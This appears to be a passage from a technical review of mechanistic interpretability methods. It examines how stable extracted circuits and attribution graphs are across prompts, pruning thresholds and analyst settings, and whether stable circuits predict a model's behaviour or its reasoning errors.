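That figure is hard to reconcile with two independent routes. The subgraphs, A and B, share 96 edges, so removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. If B were a complete second route, we would expect the model to still do the task without A, but it does worse than guessing. Either the shared edges are essential to both subgraphs, or B's remaining edges cannot do the task while the rest of the model is active. The first possibility would mean that A and B share an important core, and the second would support the objection.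 The search also favors subgraphs whose removal breaks the model, so the drop partly reflects how the subgraphs were chosen.

Chen and colleagues also used a search method called Edge Pruning to find two kinds of IOI circuit. The first kind only had to choose the right name, while the second had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The lowest Jaccard similarity between any two circuits was 0.064 within the first kind and 0.340 within the second. Chen and colleagues think theRoader requirement keeps edges that support the model's output in general rather than the task. But the narrower requirement may also admit solutions that the model never uses, some of which the broader one would exclude.

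To decide between the two views, one could compare the activations inside each isolated subgraph with those on the same edges in a normal run. One could also run the full model, replace the activations on one subgraph's edges with those from a prompt with the opposite answer, and see whether the model's answer changes. If it changed for A and for B, even when the edges they share were left out of the replacement, the claim that both are active would have much better support. The objection is weaker for the Pythia circuits, because the ablated edges there carried ordinary activations from a similar prompt.

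### Listing every explanation of a small network

Both experiments used search methods that might have missed a better circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

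XOR has more than one natural algorithm. One checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another checks for "the first but not the second", then for "the second but not the first", and accepts either. Both algorithms always give the same answer, but their intermediate values differ.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. They listed every part of the network that could compute XOR alone, then looked for logical steps that matched its activations. They also started from candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values. Neither approach gave a unique result:

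- Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers without error.
- A single circuit could have several valid interpretations.
- Two different algorithms both passed every interchange test.
- The same algorithm could match several different groups of neurons.

Zero ablation can't explain the last two findings, because the interchange tests ran on the complete network. Even a perfect score on an interchange test may be consistent with more than one algorithm. However, XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong account has few chances to fail. A language task has many more inputs to test an account against, but there are also many more candidate explanations for what a language model does.

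Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. They discuss accepting any explanation that predicts a network's behaviour or lets people control it, as well as stricter criteria for those who want a single answer. For XOR, the choice between algorithms doesn't affect prediction, because the algorithms agree on all four inputs. In a language model the choice can matter, as with the two rules that fit every standard IOI prompt.

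### Comparing sets of implementations

If one algorithm can have many circuits, comparing single circuits is a poor way to compare algorithms. Sun and Toneva instead treat two algorithms as equivalent when every network that implements one also implements the other. Their measure, called congruity, approximates this for two models without anyone having to write the algorithms down:

1. Take one model and alter parts outside its circuit, to produce a variant that should still use the same algorithm.
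2. Measure how well a linear transformation maps the first model's internal representations onto the variant's, and how well one maps them onto the second model's.
3. Score 1 if the variant is at least as close as the second model, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat with the two models' roles reversed, and add up the scores over n rounds.

With s for the total score,

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models use the same algorithm, the variant should be closer about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If the variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

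In the networks that check a list for duplicates, congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On IOI, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier circuit studies, which found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models.

These tests compared different models, but Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks in GPT-2, which is closer to comparing prompts. The tasks were predicting the next token and labelling words by part of speech. Congruity with the labelling task was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which they expected to depend mostly on grammar.

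Congruity still faces the problem of non-unique circuits, because its first step needs a list of parts that the model can do without. A part outside one sufficient circuit may belong to another, so two researchers who start from different IOI circuits could alter different parts and get different variants of the same model. Using variants based on several circuits would show how much the choice of circuit matters.

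### Reading a low overlap score

The rare-word and common-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B have a Jaccard similarity of 0.37, just below the 0.385 for repeated extractions from the same frequency band. In the small trained models, the circuits for the two rules have a similarity of 0.21, far below the 0.79 for repeated extractions from the same rule. A low score is evidence that the prompts affected the extraction only if it is well below the score for repeats. Even then, only a transfer test can show that the circuits cannot do each other's work.

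When circuits transfer despite low overlap, Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of the variation between them. The extraction may be unstable, several subgraphs may each be enough for the task, or the model may contain several independent routes. They have direct evidence for the first two, but their results do not establish the third.

Independent routes make it hardest to extend test results to a new prompt. If the model always uses one mechanism and the extraction selects different parts of it, premise 2 (that the new prompt uses the same mechanism as the tested ones) may still be true. But if the model uses one route on the tested prompts and another on the new one, premise 2 is false. This can happen even if both routes work on every prompt tried so far, so successful transfer in both directions cannot rule it out.

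## Pruning thresholds and other analyst choices

Two graphs can also differ because of the analyst's settings. Software prunes an attribution graph before the comparison starts, and in a circuit search the analyst also chooses a cut-off, what to measure and how to ablate. Some of these choices change the result more than changing the prompt does.

### Ranking nodes by influence

Ameisen and colleagues prune an attribution graph by ranking its nodes according to their direct and indirect influence on the output.

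1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, then divide the weights entering each node by their total. Each node's incoming edges now add up to 1. Call the table of these shares A.
2. Multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. For each node, multiply its total share in each possible output token by the probability that the model gives to that token. The sum is the node's influence.
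4. Keep nodes from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total influence.
5. Recalculate the shares in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep edges from the top in the same way.

Suppose the only output receives 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y, and Y receives half its input from X. The direct path gives X a share of 0.75, and the path through Y adds 0.25 × 0.5, so X has an influence of 0.875. Y has an influence of 0.25 even though it lowers the output. Like weighted Jaccard similarity, influence does not show changes of sign.

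Influence is also relative. If a second prompt activates one more strong feature, the other features' shares of the influence fall, even if those features contribute as much as before, and some may drop below the cut-off.

The ranking roughly reflects what happens in the model. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, the influence of one on the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. That is good enough to separate major features from trivial ones, but not to order two features of similar influence.

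### Default settings

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep about 80 per cent of the influence when pruning nodes and about 98 per cent when pruning edges. This typically leaves 10 per cent of the nodes and 0.2 per cent of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

The *circuit-tracer* library has the same command-line defaults, 0.8 and 0.98, according to the PyPI page for a fork of the library, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. The example code in the paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 0.8 and 0.95, so two people who follow different instructions for the same tool can get different edges from the same prompt.

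The pruning rule is also ambiguous about whether to keep the node that takes the total past the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues describe the kept nodes as responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence, which suggests adding nodes until the total reaches 80 per cent. But their pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below 80 per cent, so it usually stops one node earlier.

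By default, *circuit-tracer* traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95 per cent of the probability. A prompt for which one token has nearly all the probability may therefore have a single output node, while a rewording that spreads the probability more widely may have ten. The two graphs then trace different sets of outputs. Users can avoid this by tracing one chosen token, or the difference between two.

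### Two similar graphs at an 80 per cent cut

Suppose two prompts activate the same five features, with these invented influences:

| Feature | Prompt 1 | Running total | Prompt 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| F2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| F3 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| F4 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| F5 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

A cut at 80 per cent keeps three features for prompt 1 and four for prompt 2. The Jaccard similarity of the pruned sets is 3/4, or 0.75. The weighted Jaccard similarity on all five influences is 0.96/1.04, or 0.92. No influence differs by more than 0.02 between the prompts, so the cut exaggerates a small difference. The pseudocode's rule keeps two features for prompt 1 and three for prompt 2, which lowers the unweighted Jaccard similarity to 0.67.

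The mismatch depends on the threshold. At 75 per cent both prompts keep F1 to F3, and at 85 per cent both keep F1 to F4, so the similarity is 1 at either threshold. The sets differ only when the threshold lies between the two prompts' running totals for the same feature, such as 0.77 and 0.81. These gaps add up to 0.11, so about one threshold in nine would produce a mismatch here. Trying several thresholds would show that the mismatch comes from the choice of threshold, as would keeping the top three features on both prompts.

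Pruning can also hide a difference. If the influences were instead 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07 on prompt 1 and 0.30, 0.28, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.07 on prompt 2, pruning at 80 per cent would keep F1 to F3 on both prompts, and the sets would match perfectly. But F1 has most of the influence in the first graph, while F1 to F3 have nearly equal influence in the second, and the weighted similarity is only 0.54. Reporting both the weighted score before pruning and the set score after pruning would guard against both errors.

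### Thousands of settings for one task

Mahale varied seven choices at once when finding circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small: the discovery objective, the ablation, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the threshold for circuit size, the prompt variant and the random seed. He took every option from a published implementation and registered his analysis plan in advance. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven discovery objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. For 8,279 of those, no circuit satisfied the threshold rule. He compared the circuits from the remaining 7,561 and found that they shared a median of only 4 per cent of their edges.

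Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same technical documentation about a model under the EU's AI Act. Mahale therefore used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour is located and how widely it is spread. The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the circuits, was that the behaviour comes from a widely distributed set of parts in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5 per cent, was that it comes from a sparse set in the late layers.

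Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes. The real circuits therefore contain some stable information about location, but not enough to keep analysts from contradicting one another.

Even the 27.1 per cent figure is an average over different groups. About nine-tenths of the same-size pairs are either two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits. With a slightly fuller statement, 45 per cent of the 10-edge pairs disagree and none of the 10,000-edge pairs do. Agreement among the largest circuits is uninformative, because even random circuits of 1,000 edges or more all produce the same statement.

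Mahale also measured how much disagreement would remain if everyone made one of the choices in the same way:

| Choice held fixed | Pairs of statements that still differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

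Holding the metric constant removes 13.8 percentage points of disagreement, about 16 times as much as holding the prompt variant constant. An analyst who used one metric for the first prompt and another for the second could easily mistake the effect of the metric for an effect of wording. The table doesn't show that wording hardly matters, because Mahale tried only two prompt variants, against four metrics, and because two circuits can have quite different edges and still yield the same statement about layers.

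These results come from a single-author preprint of August 2026 that covers one model and one task. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160M but not yet run it. The surviving circuits also represent the metrics unequally. The threshold rule discarded 78 per cent of the combinations that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit does the task alone. It discarded almost none that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops without the circuit. More than half of the 7,561 surviving circuits therefore come from comprehensiveness, and a circuit can pass on that metric without being able to do the task alone.

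### Whether Mahale's circuits are interchangeable

An obvious objection is that the circuits might be different samples of the same mechanism, as in the phantom specialization that the Pythia experiments found. Disagreement between statements would then show only which sample an analyst happened to get. Mahale replies that interchangeable circuits should be right and wrong on the same prompts. He measures this with Cohen's kappa,

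κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two circuits with those accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, so nearly all of the agreement was what their accuracies alone would produce. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

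The smallest circuits, those with 10 edges, weaken this reply. They make up a third of the collection, and their average accuracy is 0.51, about the same as guessing between the two names. If two circuits give random outputs, their kappa will be near zero whatever edges they contain. Their disagreement shows that neither circuit does the task, so it isn't evidence about whether two working circuits do it in the same way.

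Mahale points out that kappa stays between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size, even though accuracy reaches 0.95. This result is harder to dismiss, but at high accuracy kappa depends almost entirely on a few errors. Suppose two circuits each fail on 5 of 100 prompts. If the failures don't overlap, the circuits agree on 90 prompts and kappa is −0.05. If they share one failure, the circuits agree on 92 and kappa is 0.16. In either case, both circuits are right on at least 90 of the same prompts, and kappa doesn't measure whether they use the same mechanism on those prompts.

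The failures may also come from the ablation. The intact model rarely prefers the wrong name, so most of a circuit's errors result from what the analyst substituted for the missing parts, and Mahale's combinations differ in that substitution. The seed also determines which prompts are sampled, and kappa would be near zero by construction for any two circuits scored on different prompts, so the comparison needs one common test set.

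A better test would leave out circuits below, say, 90 per cent accuracy and then run each remaining circuit on prompts from the other variant. The circuits from the larger Pythia models all worked well, so Mahale's result does not contradict the finding of phantom specialization. His circuits show how far the choice of settings can change a description of the model, but not whether the accurate circuits describe one mechanism or several.

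### How edge scores vary from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability to the scores of individual edges. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time, and calculated the coefficient of variation of each edge's score (its standard deviation divided by the absolute value of its mean). It was often around 0.5, and often exceeded 1 when the scores were EAP's gradient estimates.

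Exact patching always gives the same score for a given prompt and its corrupted version, so a coefficient of 0.5 reflects real differences in how much the edge matters from case to case. The additional variation under EAP is estimation error, so a comparison of two per-prompt circuits found with EAP mixes real differences with error.

Averaging over prompts reduces this variation slowly. If the standard deviation of an edge's score equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of that mean (1/√100). The difference between two such edges has a standard error of about 14 per cent if their errors are independent, so their scores must differ by about 28 per cent for us to be fairly confident which ranks higher. Edges near the cut-off are often closer than that, so another sample of prompts may swap their order even if the mechanism has not changed.

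Méloux and colleagues then repeatedly ran the whole extraction with EAP-IG on bootstrap samples of the original prompts, on fresh prompts from the program that generates the task, and on paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between circuits from the same column, for IOI and for completing a war's end date.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh prompts | Paraphrased prompts |
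|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, end date | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, end date | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

With subject–verb agreement included, which they did not paraphrase, the averages for the first two columns rise to 0.56 and 0.79.

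On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than drawing fresh prompts did. Llama-3.2-1B on end dates is the one clear exception. For the instruction-tuned model on IOI, similarity was 0.74 with paraphrased prompts and 0.76 with fresh ones. Without the fresh prompts for comparison, the 0.74 might have looked like an effect of wording.

The bootstrap column is puzzling because a bootstrap average should vary about as much as the average of a fresh sample of the same size, yet the bootstrap circuits were far less stable than those from fresh prompts. They also matched the full model much less closely. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, they disagreed with it on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for the circuits from fresh prompts. Méloux and colleagues treat the bootstrap as a simulation of limited sample size, but the conditions probably also differed in some other way, such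 as the number of prompts. Taking 0.43 as the noise floor for the paraphrases would be a mistake, because almost any change of wording would then appear harmless.

Changing the method had a larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one change of estimator on IOI produced a 9-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the 6-edge median circuit. All seven IOI circuits in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so the search was unstable on a task where it had not found a working circuit.

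The results for GPT-2 small were more encouraging. The 330 circuits found for the end-date task, using many combinations of settings, included only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges in total. Of those, 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits. Changing the settings mostly changed which edges were selected from this small pool, a pattern that can't be seen from pairwise overlap.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average similarity over at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes, with every sample giving the same circuit.

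### Larger samples give more stable circuits

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) tested how sample size affects the circuits extracted from image classifiers. Their method resembles ACDC. It patches edges with activations from a copy of the image in which software has painted over the object, and keeps the edges needed to recognise, for example, a zebra. For each class, they extracted 20 circuits from different samples, using 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 images at a time.

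Circuits for the same class became more similar with each increase in sample size. Similarity between circuits from different samples of the same class was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90 per cent of the runs for a class. Edges leaving attention heads were the least stable.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping subgraphs can perform the same function. Sampling noise must account for part of the disagreement, because adding images made the circuits more alike and their similarity was still rising at the largest sample. It would take larger samples to see whether the similarity levels off below 1, as redundancy would predict. If the circuits also grew with the sample, some of the rise could be due to their size.

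A comparison of circuits from two sets of language prompts should use the same number of prompts from each set. A circuit from 50 prompts will differ from a circuit from 500 partly because the first is noisier. For the same reason, a noise floor measured with 500 prompts per circuit is too low for circuits from 50.

### Measuring a difference against the noise floor

These results suggest a procedure for comparing two sets of prompts. The procedure repeats the extraction, whereas Rai and colleagues kept each circuit fixed when they estimated their noise floor.

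1. Choose the metric, the ablation and the output to explain before looking at any results, and use the same choices for both sets.
2. Draw several non-overlapping samples of equal size from each set, and extract a circuit from each sample.
3. Give every circuit the same number of edges, or the same number of features in the case of attribution graphs.
4. With 1 minus the Jaccard similarity as the distance, calculate the average distance between circuits from set 1 (W₁), between circuits from set 2 (W₂), and between circuits from different sets (B). The excess is B − (W₁ + W₂)/2.
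5. Reassign the circuits to the two sets in every possible way and count how often the excess is at least as large.
6. Repeat the comparison at several sizes, and with at least one other metric and one other ablation.

Step 5 sets a minimum number of extractions for step 2. With three extractions per set, the six circuits can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the p-value cannot be below 0.10. Four per set allow 35 splits and a lowest possible p-value of about 0.03, and five allow 126 splits and a lowest possible p-value of about 0.008.

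Suppose, with invented figures, that the excess is 0.11 for circuits of 100 edges, 0.12 for 200 and 0.10 for 500. The prompt sets then differ in a way that doesn't depend on the cut-off. If the excess is 0.12 at 200 edges but vanishes at 100 and 500, it is more likely to be an accident of the chosen cut-off, as in the five-feature example. The results should report W₁ and W₂ separately, because the excess can also be positive when one set only gives noisier circuits than the other.

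Running the software again on the same prompt should give essentially the same attribution graph, so a noise floor estimated from identical reruns would be close to zero and any rewording would seem to matter. One can instead estimate the floor from prompts that differ only in details the comparison is meant to ignore. To test whether wording matters, for example, the floor could be the distance between graphs for prompts with the same wording but different cities, measured on supernodes grouped by role.

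Analysts can also vary the transcoder. For Gemma-2-2B, *circuit-tracer* offers a set of single-layer transcoders and two cross-layer ones, which have about 426,000 and 2.5 million features. Features from different transcoders share no labels, so their graphs can't be matched directly. But analysts can compare the same two prompts within each transcoder and check whether, in all three, the pair is more alike than, say, two prompts from different tasks.

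When the floor is high, an excess near zero is weak evidence that two prompt sets share a mechanism. Suppose two circuits of 200 edges differ in four edges, all of them essential on one of the prompt sets. The distance between the circuits is only 0.04, which would be too small to detect among repeats that are 0.4 apart. Using more prompts per sample would lower the floor, but an analyst would still have to ablate the four edges to find out whether they matter.

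## Whether stable circuits predict consistent behaviour

The graphs for two prompts may match far better than the noise floor, at several cut-offs and under more than one metric. The match is useful to a tester only if it helps predict the model's answer on the new prompt. Several researchers have looked for a link between stable circuits and correct answers, but they mean different things by "stable".

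### Ranking every edge

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares circuits without pruning them. Each edge e gets the score

c(e) = average of [L(model with e ablated) − L(intact model)],

where L measures the model's performance on a prompt and the average runs over the prompts of one subtask. The full list of scores is a "soft circuit". To compare two soft circuits, one ranks all the edges by score in each and calculates Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if ρ is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if

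min over partitions [average of ρ(c_s, c_s′)] > ε.

A partition divides the task into subtasks, for instance by the number of digits in a sum. The subtasks s and s′ are two random draws from the partition, weighted by how common each subtask is. Taking the minimum means the model has to be stable under the least favourable partition considered.

This score has no cut-off, so it doesn't depend on where the circuit is pruned. But ρ gives every edge the same weight, and most edges barely affect any one task. If 1,000 of 79,000 edges matter, the other 78,000 largely determine ρ. It can be low because the ranking of unimportant edges is noisy, or high because general-purpose edges rank similarly on any text.

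Sun applied the method to Gemma-2-2B on sums of two numbers with one to eight digits each (64 subtasks). At α = 0.6 the subtasks formed about five clusters: numbers of equal length, lengths that differ by one, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a one-digit second number. A model that treated addition as commutative should process an eight-digit number and a two-digit number the same way in either order. The two orders fell into different clusters, so Sun expected their accuracy to differ. On 1,000 sums per subtask, Gemma was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 per cent.

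Of the three case studies, this comes closest to a prediction, but the clusters could not have shown which order would be harder, because ρ is symmetric. The number of clusters also depends heavily on α. There is one cluster at 0.4, and 80 per cent of all the clusters appear between 0.58 and 0.79, so small changes to α matter near 0.6. A stronger test would measure how well ρ predicts the accuracy gap across all 2,016 pairs of subtasks, and whether it predicts the gap better than the digit counts alone.

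Within two of the clusters, the curve b − c × 0.95^(ax), where x is the number of digits, fitted the accuracies with an R² above 0.99. Sun chose a, b and c to fit accuracies already measured. With three free parameters and only about eight subtasks per cluster, the curve would fit almost any smooth decline well, whatever the circuits looked like.

The second case study used phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Boolean expressions. Adding parentheses cannot change the answer if an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, but it can if the expression also contains "and". For example, "(not False) and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. Sun compared the circuits for expressions with and without parentheses in three groups, and they differed in all three.

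In the group with only "not", Sun counted the change of circuit as a fault, and adding parentheses lowered accuracy by 40 per cent. In the groups that also had "and", or "and" and "or", Sun counted it as a sign that the model respects the order of operations, and accuracy stayed fairly steady. The correlations alone were not enough to distinguish these cases, which required knowledge of the task. Sun accepts this, and writes that more stability is not always better.

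In the last case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged statements such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown", which is false because Cazorla plays soccer. Sun randomly divided the statements into five groups. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, raised the models' accuracy and made the groups' circuits more similar.

Random groups contain the same kind of prompt, so this similarity measures sampling noise, as Sun acknowledges. Written-out reasoning also gives many more tokens per prompt, and edge scores based on more tokens may be steadier even if the reasoning is no more consistent. Two ways of prompting in two models are too few to establish that stability predicts accuracy.

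### A guarantee about the circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee of stability. Their method works with any circuit search:

1. Delete each prompt or image from the dataset with probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the search on what remains.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the search selects each part of the model.
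4. Keep a part if a statistical test shows that its true selection rate is above a threshold τ. Reject it if the rate of exclusion is above τ, and otherwise abstain.

The final circuit contains only the parts that step 4 keeps. The guarantee rests on a short argument. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r items in the dataset. These edits affect a run only if at least one edited item survives the deletion in step 1, which happens with probability 1 − p^r at most. No part's selection rate can move by more than that. A part that started above τ therefore keeps a majority as long as

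τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 1/2, or r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p.

For images, the researchers used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the certificate covers one edit. For GPT-2 small, they reached 59 edits by setting p = 0.99. But those datasets had only 100 prompts, so a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of runs (0.99^100) keep none. The certificate therefore mostly concerns circuits found from a few prompts at a time, and it depends on how the software handles an empty sample.

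The paper's theorem states that every certified decision stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. For example, suppose the search selects a part in every run, and a replacement image makes the search drop that part whenever the image survives deletion. With p = 0.6, the selection rate falls from 1 to 0.6. This is still a majority but is below 0.95, so a second certification would abstain and leave the part out of the circuit.

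Neither version guarantees anything about the model's answers, because the certificate covers only edits to the dataset used to find the circuit. If adding a new prompt to that dataset leaves the circuit unchanged, the model may still process that prompt differently, because the vote reflects what most of the prompts have in common.

### Accuracy on shifted data

Anani and colleagues measured behaviour separately. They used a search with voting to find circuits on ordinary data, then ran those circuits on shifted data with the rest of the model removed. They compared them with circuits found by the same search without voting. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

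| Test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResNet-101, an image classifier* | | | |
| ImageNet (not shifted) | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-C (blurred) | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the label set) | 81 | 93 | 98 |
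| *GPT-2 small* | | | |
| IOI with distracting text | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Harder IOI with distracting text | 79 | 85 | 91 |
| Later year, with distracting text | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are right 94 per cent of the time and the model 7 per cent, so anyone who used the circuits to predict the model's accuracy would greatly overestimate it. On the harder IOI prompts, the circuit is right on 91 of 100 and the model on 79, so they disagree on at least 12.

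Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The researchers ran each class's circuit only on images of that class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score 100 per cent. The 98 per cent score on ImageNet-O strengthens this suspicion. Its objects are outside the label set, so the circuits seem to be assigning their own class to pictures of something else. Running each circuit on other classes' images would show whether it gives the same answer regardless of the picture.

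For each test set, the researchers reported the circuit size that gave the highest accuracy on that set, and they chose p and τ for GPT-2 small the same way. These figures are therefore not predictions made in advance either.

The voting does make circuits easier to reproduce. Over 40 repeats on the same images, certified circuits had an average overlap of 0.97. They also changed less than ordinary circuits on most datasets when the researchers repeated the search on shifted images. This stability could lower the noise floor when comparing two prompt sets.

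### When one word changes the graph

Linking graphs to the model's answers requires measuring both on the same prompts. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured both on questions with a single word added to the end. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or an insult of low, medium or high toxicity. Adding one word changes the question less than a full rewording does, and it leaves the right answer the same.

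Seven models answered 900 questions from three benchmarks, on school science, arithmetic and exam subjects, using one token per answer. Random words lowered accuracy in all seven, from 24.4 to 15.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B but only from 64.7 to 60.3 per cent in GPT-5-nano. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant, so the one-token format probably causes much of the loss.

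The researchers then built attribution graphs for three small models. For each question, they measured how much each feature's activation varied across the added words. They called the quarter of features that varied least "core nodes" and the quarter that varied most "variant nodes". The table gives percentage changes relative to the question without an added word. The activation figures come from the science questions. The accuracy figures cover two of the models and all three benchmarks.

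| Added word | Core activation | Variant activation | Accuracy, Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | −40 | +108 | −18.6 | +6.0 |
| Random | −32 | +155 | −35.7 | −10.0 |
| Low toxicity | −32 | +114 | −34.8 | +3.5 |
| Medium toxicity | −42 | +145 | −30.7 | +4.5 |
| High toxicity | −39 | +163 | −36.1 | +6.5 |

Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words redirect computation from stable reasoning features to features that are sensitive to wording. But the researchers chose the variant nodes because they changed, so these nodes were bound to change more than core nodes. The most active features also tend to match the added word, as a feature for "banana" does. Any graph that includes the last word of the prompt has to change when that word does, whether or not the model answers the question differently.

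The changes in the graphs track the changes in accuracy in Gemma but not in Llama. Across the five kinds of word, the rank correlation between the rise in variant activation and the loss of accuracy is 0.9 for Gemma and −0.1 for Llama. None of Llama's accuracy changes is significant. With only five conditions, even the correlation of 0.9 has a p-value of about 0.08, and the activations are not specific to either model.

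The averages are also weak evidence about any single question, because the shifts in variant activation on the science questions are small compared with the variation between questions (Cohen's d of at most 0.11). A more direct test would take the questions that a model answers correctly without the added word and check whether adding the word makes it answer wrongly more often where the graph changes most.

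### Predicting errors one step at a time

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used attribution graphs to predict which individual reasoning steps were wrong. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems, and built a graph for each step. They reduced each graph to statistics, including the number of active features, their strength and influence, the density of connections, and the model's confidence in its next token. They then trained a classifier on these statistics, using labelled examples.

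They compared it with methods that use only the output probabilities or the hidden activations. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Tested on | Best other method | Trained on same type | Trained on another type | Trained on all three |
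|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.62 (arithmetic), 0.46 (word problems) | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 (Boolean), 0.55 (word problems) | 0.91 |
| Word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44 (Boolean), 0.57 (arithmetic) | 0.71 |

The statistics contain information about errors that the other methods miss. But the classifier works well only on the types of problem it was trained on. It beat the best other method in only one of the six transfers to a new type, and did worse than chance in two. A tester facing a new kind of prompt has no labelled errors of that kind to train on.

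The graph's shape seems to contribute little of the signal. On arithmetic, removing the shape statistics lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the statistics on feature activation and influence lowered it to 0.88. These drops may understate the value of shape if other statistics carry some of the same information.

Errors are also rare, at 1.2 per cent of the arithmetic steps, which makes even a classifier with a good AUROC hard to use. To catch 95 per cent of the errors, the classifier has to flag 37 per cent of the correct steps as well. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms.

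When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics for word problems in two dimensions, the incorrect steps fell within the range of the correct ones, though some correct steps fell in areas with no incorrect ones. They describe many errors as near misses. This overlap is a problem for anyone matching graphs, because a graph that resembles those of correct steps may still come from an incorrect one.

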